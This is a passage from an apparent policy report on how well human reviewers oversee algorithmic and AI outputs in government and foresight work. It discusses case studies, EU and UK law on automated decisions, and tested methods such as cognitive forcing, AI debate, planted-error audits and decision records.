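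For part of the early period, a technical fault miscalculated some of the tool's input data, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. This accidentally gave researchers something close to a planted-error experiment in a working agency. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

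The workers could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's history in the county's records. Many had probably also made these decisions before the county introduced the tool, so they had the practical knowledge that Bainbridge feared automation would erode. They could doubt a score of 18 without suspecting a software fault if nothing in the call or the file seemed alarming.

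The study defines an error as a gap between the score the worker saw and the score the tool should have produced, but even the correct score is only an estimate. It also shows only that workers deferred less to wrong scores, not that they caught most of them.

A later study of the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), covers four years, during which workers disagreed with about a third of the scores. If the county had followed the tool alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points. The workers' decisions reduced this to nine. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the tool could not take into account. The effect of their decisions on accuracy was more mixed.

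Like the hotline worker, the hydrologist who knows that farmers stopped reporting their wells can notice when an output conflicts with something learned elsewhere. A foresight generalist without such local knowledge is closer to the Polish counsellor, who had a category on a screen and little to compare it with.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight

The EDPS guidance lists assumptions that organisations often make when they put a person in charge of an automated system, and gives a real case for each. Most of its examples come from medicine, transport and decisions about individuals. The last column of the table below adds an invented example of how each assumption could fail in foresight.

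| Mistaken assumption | Case in the EDPS guidance | Possible failure in foresight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions will match those the designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot missed a white truck against a bright sky | A model extrapolates from ordinary droughts to one with no precedent |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks | A tool summarises a baffling report as confidently as a routine one |
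| Automation does not influence human judgment | Wrong suggestions made radiologists less accurate | An expert edits the model's four futures and never thinks of a fifth |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool's risk ratings | A briefing note repeats the model's ranking of options |
| The reviewer has authority to decide | Advisers could not change the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 | An expert may comment on a report but not delay it |
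| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control | Experts polish the text while the model picks the drivers |
| The reviewer has a practical way to override | Polish counsellors lacked time, guidance and clear information | Software merges signals and hides the originals |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice led clinicians to choose worse antidepressants | A fluent reason for dropping a signal ends the discussion |
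| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Doctors could not reliably correct IBM's cancer treatment tool | A ministry buys a tool that invents sources because experts will check |
| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training on a violence risk score | The instructions say only "check the output" |
| Reviewers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a show before a fatal crash | An expert receives 400 summaries on a Friday afternoon |
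| Reviewers have suitable intentions | Robodebt staff worked to volume targets | A department that wants the plant approves high demand forecasts |

The guidance then adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. A reviewer needs a means to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to act on that judgment, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish counsellors could formally intervene, but they largely lacked the information and freedom they needed. The Robodebt staff could stop a notice, but their targets gave them a reason not to. The hotline workers came closest to meeting all four conditions, although they needed permission for some overrides.

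The EDPS also recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone and build its safeguards accordingly. For a foresight team, this would mean testing a scenario tool as strictly as if no expert were going to read the output. This is sensible because the team will seldom know how much its experts relied on the tool.

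### The argument that oversight rules make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some ban decisions made without human involvement, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require that the human involvement be meaningful.

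All of these policies rely on people being able to judge an algorithm's advice well. Green reviews evidence that they mostly can't, because they defer to wrong advice and override right advice, and do so based on their own biases. If he is right, requiring a reviewer does little to protect the people the algorithm affects.

In his view, the rule still does harm. An agency that cannot defend a flawed or controversial algorithm on its merits can defend it by saying that it "only advises" an official. The promise of review lets the agency adopt a tool that it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When the tool does damage, the official who approved the output is the obvious person to blame. The people who built the tool, bought it and set the official's workload are further from the decision and harder to hold responsible.

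The records support parts of this argument. According to the EDPS, the providers of IBM's cancer tool relied on doctors to catch its mistakes, though many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. The Polish scheme made counsellors responsible for categories that some managers would not let them change. In Angelova and colleagues' study, nine in ten judges made worse decisions when they used their discretion.

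The best reply starts with the fact that some reviewers, such as the remaining judges and the Allegheny hotline staff, do catch errors. That reviewers fail on average therefore doesn't show that review must fail. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends largely on relationships among people, not only on the reviewer's relationship with the machine. On this view, the counsellors' relationship with their managers was what needed repair. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly holds the institution responsible for the reviewer's competence and incentives.

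A second argument for oversight rules is that reviewers do more than catch errors. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) draws on work by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who found that organisations put people into automated processes for many reasons, such as to justify a decision, take responsibility for it or slow it down.

Green can accept most of this, since he doesn't propose to remove people from decisions. He proposes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before deployment. Allegheny County might pass such a test, and the Polish job centres would almost certainly have failed it. The disagreement is therefore about the burden of proof. Most oversight rules let an agency assume that its reviewers are effective until someone shows otherwise, while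 Green would require the agency to show this first.

His position is persuasive for outputs that have a right answer, since an agency can measure how often its reviewers catch errors in old cases before it relies on them. It fits scenarios less well, because no foresight unit could prove that its experts improve a scenario for 2060, and requiring proof would rule out expert review along with the AI. But his warning about legitimacy applies fully to scenarios. A ministry that labels an AI-written scenario set "reviewed by experts" gains credibility from the label, and it should be able to say whether the experts checked facts, chose among values or merely accepted responsibility.

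### When the law counts a decision as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally bars organisations from making a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it would have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as the refusal of a loan or a social benefit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person gives explicit consent.

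Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the word "solely". Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review", so an official who approves every score does not take the decision outside Article 22. The guidelines set no minimum number of overrides or minimum review time.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks and other businesses. The court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank decides on the loan. An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 simply by leaving the final decision to someone else. The ruling makes the override rate legally relevant, since it would be hard to argue that Polish counsellors did not draw strongly on a category that they left unchanged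 99.4% of the time.

People also have a right to an explanation. Rijo reports that in a 2025 ruling, the same court required organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person's data. If organisations consider part of this a trade secret, they must submit that part to the authority or court rather than refuse to answer.

In October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because its software had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings without human involvement. The European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed. The case concerned fully automated decisions by a private company, so it doesn't settle how much review would have been enough.

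Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have generally allowed significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on those involving sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations making these decisions must inform the person affected and let them comment on the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. But Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI materially influenced it.

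An agency has an incentive to add a reviewer because it then owes the affected person fewer specific protections than if it admitted that its decision was automated. The person loses little if the review is good, but a poor review that passes as meaningful leaves them without a careful decision or the safeguards that would have helped them challenge a careless one.

In September 2026, the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes its statement that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers need permission to act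 on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

A reviewer who reads the AI's answer before forming her own opinion would often struggle to meet the committee's standard. The standard is only a recommendation to the government, so British agencies don't yet have to follow it.

The EDPS guidance sets an even higher bar by counting human oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of the decisions. An official who spends an hour on each case but introduces more errors than she corrects would not meet that definition, though her involvement could well be enough under the GDPR. The EDPS says that it is not offering a legal interpretation, and the difference between the two standards matters when an agency reports that its review is "meaningful".

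### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The GDPR applies to the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act applies mainly to the design of the system. Providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk have to build them so that a person can oversee them. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, this includes enabling that person to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, to stop the system, and to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

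Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan despite their training. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the Act places the awareness duty on providers, although the bias also depends on how the organisation using the system sets up the work. A provider can display a warning about the bias, but it can't reduce a Polish counsellor's workload. The paper also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce, because a regulator would need a way to tell whether a reviewer was aware of the bias.

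Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement comes closer to addressing the causes of the Polish failure.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as deciding on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, but according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies had finished only one, on quality management,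 so providers do not yet have an official standard that describes adequate human oversight.

### The duty to find out enough

British courts apply a much older test that doesn't depend on personal data or on a list of risky uses. It comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools, but after an election the new council decided to keep them. This meant selecting pupils before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to replace the schools as originally planned.

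The minister lost in court. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

Huq argues that this duty to inquire extends to decisions made with the help of AI. If an AI recommendation materially influences an official, she should look into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable enough for the purpose. The more she relies on it, the more she should find out. An official who signs a recommendation without knowing whether anyone has tested the tool might then have acted unlawfully, even if she spent a long time reading the output.

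The test is lenient, however. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court explained that public authorities mainly decide for themselves how far to inquire. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. A 2019 judgment is somewhat stricter, holding that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

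Scholars disagree about whether the existing test is strict enough for AI. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that it is, and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks it is sufficient, because once an official relies heavily on a system, a rational decision requires information about the system's reliability. His solution would need no new law, but judges would have to decide how much reliance counts as heavy, and officials often can't report accurately how much an AI influenced them.

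AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025) notes that there had been very few British court challenges to automated decisions in ten years, although automation is common in government. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has taken on a project in this area. Mondaq's *AI and public law* reports that the commission considers basic questions unanswered, including whether a public body may use automation to carry out a given statutory function.

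### Which duties reach a foresight report

Most of these rules protect individuals from decisions about them. Foresight reports and policy drafts are not decisions about individuals, so the best-known oversight duties do not apply to them, though some others do.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Does it cover a foresight report or policy draft? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | No, because it makes no decision about a particular person |
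| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since February 2026 | No, for the same reason |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, because foresight is not a listed high-risk use |
| AI Act, Article 50(4), on AI-generated text | In force since August 2026 | Yes, if the ministry publishes the text to inform the public |
| Duty to inquire (Tameside) | In force in Britain | Not the report itself, but possibly a decision based on it |
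| Duty to consider consultation responses | In force in Britain | Yes, if AI analyses the responses |
| Joint Committee's proposals | Recommendations only | No |

Article 14 of the AI Act can cover one use of AI in a project and not another. The Act's list includes systems used as safety components in the supply of water. If an EU country's water ministry used AI to control safety equipment at its desalination plant, Article 14 would apply from December 2027. Article 14 would not apply if the ministry used AI to decide whether the country needs the plant, even though that decision affects far more people for far longer.

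The rule on AI-generated text is the one most likely to affect a foresight unit in the EU. Anyone who publishes such text to inform the public on matters of public interest has to disclose that AI produced it. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry that meets these conditions can therefore publish an AI-written outlook without a label. The rule sets no minimum for how many errors the reviewer has to catch or how long she has to spend, so ministries have much more reason to record that a review took place than to find out whether it worked.

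British ministries have to be more careful when they consult the public, because they must conscientiously take the responses into account. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that this also applies when they use AI to analyse large consultations. Suppose 9,000 people comment on the plan for the plant and a model summarises their comments in two pages. If the summary omits an objection that only fishing villages raised, an official who reads only the summary has not considered that objection, and checking the summary for mistakes won't reveal that it is missing.

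Pinsent Masons also warns that an official with legal discretion to choose among many outcomes may not reduce that choice to accepting or rejecting an algorithm's recommendation. The firm is discussing individual decisions, but the principle could matter for policy options too. Suppose a statute lets a minister choose among several ways to secure the water supply. If the review procedure lets her only approve or reject the one a model recommends, she has fewer options than parliament gave her.

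The duty to inquire has the widest potential reach, since the Tameside case concerned a minister's intervention in school policy and not a decision based on anyone's personal data. Suppose a British minister used a statutory power to approve the desalination plant, mainly because an AI forecast showed a shortage of 80 million cubic metres. If nobody had tested the model, opponents could argue that she had not done enough to find out whether the forecast was reliable. They would have a much weaker argument if they complained that her experts had approved four scenarios and should have asked for a fifth, because a court would probably see the extra scenario as desirable but not essential.

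## Tests of ways to make review count

Most rules that require human review let the organisation choose the procedure. Researchers have proposed several procedures to make reviewers harder to sway or better at finding errors. A procedure that helps reviewers reject wrong output may also lead them to reject more correct output, so a fair test has to measure both effects.

### Recording the expert's own view first

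An expert who has written down her own answer can compare the AI's answer with it. Writing it down is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting quick acceptance of a suggestion so that people think before they use it.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing with 199 online participants, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified the correct ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Under forcing, participants either decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

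| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | AI suggestion shown immediately | AI suggestion with forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, although people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, forcing must have lowered accuracy on the others from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise says that forcing also reduces reliance on correct predictions. The three forms of forcing in the meal study did not differ significantly, so deciding first had no clear advantage over waiting.

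Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric violence risk. The methods failed particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing has made automation bias worse in some studies.

In one trial, doctors who recorded their own view first strongly resisted the AI, even when it was right. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 53 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult cases before and after seeing GPT-5's suggestions. Their accuracy rose from 25.4% to 57.5%, compared with 37.2% for 44 doctors without AI. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong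 suggestion, though it is unclear how many of the 69 cases had a wrong suggestion. But when the doctors were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, they corrected only 85 of 178 answers (48%). GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

No group in this trial saw the AI's answer first, so the trial can't show how much the order mattered. The answers doctors gave before seeing the AI's were also much worse than those of the doctors without AI (25.4% against 37.2%). Doctors who expected help may have put less effort into their first attempt. If a ministry's experts did the same, their recorded first views would be a poor guide to what they could work out alone.

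Everett and colleagues compared the two orders directly. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and doctors without AI scored 75%. The three-point difference between the orders could easily be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI was very accurate on these cases, so the trial is better evidence about the harm of delaying good advice than about protection against bad advice.

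The doctors also influenced the AI. In the expert-first group, doctors pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. Although the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the water ministry wants two independent views, it also has to hide the hydrologist's answer from the AI.

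Experts who record their own view before seeing the AI's can still be anchored by it. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimate first, then moved about halfway to the AI's, whether or not this improved their answer. They moved further under time pressure. The surest benefit of recording a first view is therefore that it lets others measure how far the AI changed the expert's answer.

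The extra time needed depends on the task. In the Everett trial, expert-first cases took about a minute longer on average, but the hydrologist would need days to write four scenarios before opening the model's. She could instead spend ten minutes noting her position on the choices that will determine the result, such as whether to count private wells. She might not enjoy this. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Buçinca's participants disliked the forcing designs, though a researcher quoted in the article expects professionals in high-stakes work to be more tolerant.

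### Showing the strongest case for each option

Experts can't weigh an alternative they haven't heard of, and the agent's output in Anthropic's trial rarely included reasons a competent analyst might choose the other option. A ministry could use one model to generate arguments for measuring water use per hectare and another to generate arguments for measuring it per tonne of crops.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this format on factual claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims after a debate between two AIs or after consulting a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time. Debate led to significantly more accurate judgments overall, mainly among people who already accepted the scientific consensus. Sceptics' accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with one adviser. The final gap of 4.7 points was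 not statistically significant, and the debate group started 2.7 points ahead, so debate added only about two points.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares debate and a single adviser with group deliberation, including groups of one person and two models that argue opposite sides. Its main conclusion, stated in the title, is a reason not to save money by using a cheap model as the judge.

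Both experiments used claims that are either true or false. For a judgment call, debate would mainly help by showing the expert that there is a choice, which the expert can then pass on to the minister. Persuasive writing is still a risk, since a written rationale made the MIT Solve evaluators more compliant without improving their decisions. With two rationales, the better-written one could sway the expert. Debate also takes more time to read, and a debate between two options can keep the expert from noticing a third, so the expert should list the options before the debate starts.

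Using AI may not be enough to make people consider opposing arguments. Choi (2026), in *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, asked 29 people whether a company should disclose a product defect. Those who had to consult an AI considered more perspectives than those who could not use one (an average of 2.3 vs. 0.9), but not significantly more arguments against their own position (2.0 vs. 1.5). With nine or ten people per group, the pilot could easily have missed a real difference.

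### Making claims easy to trace

People are more likely to check a claim when checking takes little effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer was easier than solving the task alone. For a horizon scan, this favours showing the exact supporting passage next to each claim instead of a link to a 90-page report.

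Lijo's mathematical model gives another reason to spend money on making errors easier to find. In the model, a well-informed reviewer keeps checking until another minute would cost more than it saves. When the AI improves, she checks less, so the work gets faster but the same share of errors gets through, until the AI is so good that she can stop checking. If errors become easier to find, fewer get through. In the example with a threshold of 0.85%, halving the average time to find an error from five minutes to two and a half lowers the threshold to about 0.42%. Lijo has not tested this prediction on people.

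In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people try an AI tool for literature reviews that stops for human approval at key points. Participants asked for clearer links between claims and evidence. Despite the mandatory stops, 35% reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked, and those who expected the tool to save more time tended to trust these summaries more. Participants used the tool for only about 15 minutes, and the survey measured trust rather than errors.

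Citations can also discourage checking. Some users treat their mere presence as a sign of accuracy, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). The reviewer still has to read the cited passage. If showing it were to cut the time to trace a claim from 25 minutes to ten, the hydrologist could trace 120 claims in 20 hours instead of 48, which is still less than a third of a 400-item scan.

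### Directing expert time to the items that matter

When an expert can't check everything, she should spend more time where an error is more likely or would do more harm. Lijo's model gives the best checking time for an item as

minutes = κ × ln(q(c − R)/κ)

Here q is the chance of an error, κ is the average time needed to find one, R is the time needed to repair it, and c is the time lost if nobody finds it. If the result is negative, the item isn't worth checking. With κ at five minutes and R at ten, the formula gives these times.

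| Time an undetected error would waste | 2% chance of an error | 10% chance of an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 10 hours | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 100 hours | 16 minutes | 24 minutes |

An item with a 2% chance of a very serious error deserves more time than one with a 10% chance of an ordinary error. A ministry that sends its expert only the items the model rates as low-confidence will therefore misuse her time. The figure for future water demand may decide whether the ministry builds the plant, so she should check it even if the model rates it as high-confidence.

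Displaying the model's confidence and leaving the expert to decide what to check may not be enough. Buçinca and colleagues told some participants in their experiment how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. These participants did not do significantly better than those who saw only an explanation. The software or a colleague may need to select the items for the expert to check and set aside time for them.

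She also needs to check a random sample of the items the ministry would otherwise approve unread, because a model can give wrong answers with high confidence. If a sample of 60 contains no errors, the ministry can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the rest are wrong. At 25 minutes per item, checking the sample would take 25 hours.

### Using several independent reviewers

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed, but can also change correct entries that the first one left alone. Suppose the model is right on 90% of items, and each reviewer catches 45% of its errors and changes 5% of its correct entries to wrong ones. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, whether the second reviewer helps depends on the rule for combining their judgments.

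| Rule | Errors corrected per 100 items | Right entries spoiled per 100 items | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Two reviewers, either can change an entry | 7.0 | 8.8 | −1.8 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree on a change | 2.0 | 0.2 | +1.8 |

The ministry could improve accuracy by letting either reviewer flag an entry and then checking each flagged entry against its source. If these checks always produced the right answer, accuracy would rise by seven points. In a 400-item scan, the reviewers would flag about 63 entries, and checking them at 25 minutes each would take about 26 hours, on top of the second reviewer's time.

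Real reviewers make related mistakes, especially if they trust the same sources, so a farming specialist may be a more useful second reviewer than another hydrologist. The reviewers should record their judgments before they talk, or the second may anchor on the first one's judgment.

### Using a second AI as checker

AI can check work cheaply and without fatigue. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, then ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The errors included altered statements and deletions, such as the removal of a sentence explaining how the study had calculated its main measure.

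The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times did not uncover more errors, so the gain came from combining different systems. A ministry that uses one company's model to write its scan should therefore use another company's model to check it.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about whether the researchers had reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would have asked about both, but no system did. Before the model starts, foresight experts can list what a scan must cover, which makes omissions easier to notice.

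Litvak did not measure how many of GPT-5.5's 512 comments on the ten papers were false alarms. Comments that matched no planted error could still have been correct, since the original papers had flaws of their own. The model cost about 30 cents per paper, but a person who needed three minutes to assess each comment would spend more than two and a half hours on a typical paper with 51 comments. If she accepted the false alarms without checking, the second AI would increase the mistaken-override rate.

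An AI also judged whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak spot-checked only a few of these judgments. Still, the results are close to those of another group, whose best system found 71.6% of the errors the group had planted in papers from eight research areas. Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026, and newer models probably catch more. Neither test measured how often these kinds of errors occur in real work.

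### Fatigue and skill loss

Reviewers also have to stay attentive and keep their skills. In their August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and hold that supervising them weakens both attention and skill.

The paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. Its evidence on fatigue includes accounts of "approval fatigue", in which users stop reading permission requests when they face one after another. It also cites research on experienced developers who trust an agent's plan to describe what it will do, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. This evidence shows that people take shortcuts, but it doesn't measure how many more errors reviewers miss when they are tired.

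The evidence on skills is more varied. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) brings together studies of what people can do after using AI.

| People studied | Result without AI | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52 developers learning a new programming library | Those who had learned with AI scored about 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for the others | They were learning a new skill, not losing an old one |
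| Doctors performing colonoscopies | Their detection rate for growths called adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely | The study was observational and the AI was not generative |
| 133 patent lawyers, over three months | Senior lawyers who had used AI did better on a later task, while juniors showed no average gain | It covered a single profession |
| Customer-support agents | They kept part of their productivity gain when the AI was down | Their work is more routine than foresight |

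The patent lawyers' work is the closest to a foresight analyst's because they also draft demanding texts. This study gives no sign that experienced staff lose their skills within three months. The result for juniors is more worrying, because AI improved their drafts more than those of senior lawyers, but the improvement did not carry over to unaided work. Most of the research Riva and colleagues cover measures effects over minutes to weeks, so nobody knows what ten years of reviewing AI scans would do.

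In their paper, Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies but test none of them. The remedies include breaks, rotating staff between tasks, regular work without AI, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the output. They took most of these from earlier research but present two monitoring methods as new. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

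It also suggests that poor oversight could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals could reward output that is easy to approve rather than correct. This is plausible but still a hypothesis.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions. This reply works better for coding than for horizon scanning, where reviewers mostly evaluate text. A ministry could test this by having half its analysts do one scan a month without AI, then comparing the two groups' catch rates after a year.

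### An audit of a scanning team

A foresight unit can measure its reviewers' performance by planting errors in the material they review. Suppose the water ministry prepares 400 scan entries, 380 that it has verified as correct and 20 that it has deliberately made wrong. The reviewer corrects nine of the 20 errors but also introduces errors into 19 of the correct entries.

| | Entries | Changed by the reviewer | Rate |
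| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors | 20 | 9 corrected | 45% (catch rate) |
| Right entries | 380 | 19 spoiled | 5% (mistaken-override rate) |

The log would show an agreement rate of 93%, which looks unremarkable. To find out how the review affects accuracy in normal work, the ministry has to apply the two rates to the model's usual accuracy. If the model is normally wrong on 10% of items, the reviewer gains 4.5 points by correcting wrong answers (10% × 45%) and loses 4.5 points by changing right ones (90% × 5%). Her review therefore leaves accuracy unchanged, as the break-even formula predicts.

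The team should first try to reduce mistaken overrides. Right entries outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so lowering the mistaken-override rate by one point helps as much as raising the catch rate by nine points. The ministry could require the reviewer to quote the passage that contradicts an entry before she changes it. If this halved her mistaken overrides without affecting her catches, the review would add about 2.3 points. To get the same benefit from better detection, she would have to raise her catch rate from 45% to 67.5%.

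The team should then look at the 11 errors she missed. If most were misread studies, it should show her the source passages or give her more time. If most were omissions, it should write a checklist of what the scan must cover.

These figures are uncertain because the catch rate is based on only 20 errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 68%. With the mistaken-override rate held at 5%, the review could be making the work anywhere from 2.2 points less accurate to 2.3 points more accurate. A reviewer who usually catches 60% of errors would catch nine or fewer out of 20 about one time in eight, so one audit is not enough evidence for the ministry to discipline anyone. Five audits of this size would narrow the interval to about 35–55%. Spreading the 100 errors across five audits is better than planting them all in one scan, because a reviewer who keeps finding errors will start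 looking harder than usual.

The audit is also slow, since verifying 380 entries at 25 minutes each takes about 158 hours. Later audits can be shorter, because the ministry can count the reviewer's mistaken overrides by verifying only the entries she changes. The planted errors must also be realistic. Litvak had to discard his first set because the models found them too easily. Finally, someone has to list the planted errors and remove them before the scan goes any further, or the ministry may base its plans on them.

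### A different test for scenarios

The ministry can't test reviewers with a deliberately "wrong" future, but it can compare ways of working. It could randomly assign teams either to outline their own scenarios before seeing the model's (expert-first) or to start from the model's scenarios and edit them (AI-first). Comparing both with a third group that used the model's scenarios unedited would show whether either kind of expert involvement was worth the effort.

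Raters should judge each set of scenarios as a whole, without knowing which group produced it, because scenarios that are good individually can be too similar to one another. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI product ideas appealed more to customers on average and were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%, but resembled one another more than human ideas did. The researchers also had an AI rewrite the human ideas in its own style, which made no meaningful difference to their appeal. A ministry could have all the scenario sets rewritten in one style so that raters can't guess where each came from.

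The raters could count how many distinct threats a set contains and how many weaknesses planners find when they test the desalination plan against it. In Choi's pilot, three coders who didn't know the participants' groups largely agreed when they counted only explicitly stated perspectives and counted each kind once. But Choi recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the ministry should copy the scoring but not the recruitment.

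Most foresight units are too small to run this test alone. With eight teams in each of two groups, it would reliably detect only very large differences, of about one and a half times the usual spread between teams or more. Even Everett and colleagues, with 70 doctors, had planned to detect a ten-point difference and could not tell whether a three-point difference was real. Several ministries could pool their results, or each team could work expert-first on one project and AI-first on the next.

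### What a decision record must hold

An outsider can judge a review only if the organisation recorded what the expert saw as well as what she approved. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) writes that many organisations can show that a doctor overrode an AI, but few can show which model version she used, what confidence score she saw or whether she could still intervene. A commenter adds that nobody can reconstruct what she saw, or whether the decision was still reversible, unless the system recorded it at the time.

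For a foresight project, the record should hold:

- the question and instructions given to the model, with its version and the date
- the expert's own view on the decisive choices, saved before she saw the model's output
- the output exactly as she saw it, including sources, confidence levels and any alternatives
- the items the software filtered out or merged, or at least a way to retrieve them
- each change she made, with her reason and the evidence for it
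- what she checked and left unchanged, and what she did not check
- how much time she had, and whether she could reject or delay the output
- the recommendation before and after review, and the note the official received
- for forecasts, both figures and the date when someone will compare them with the outcome

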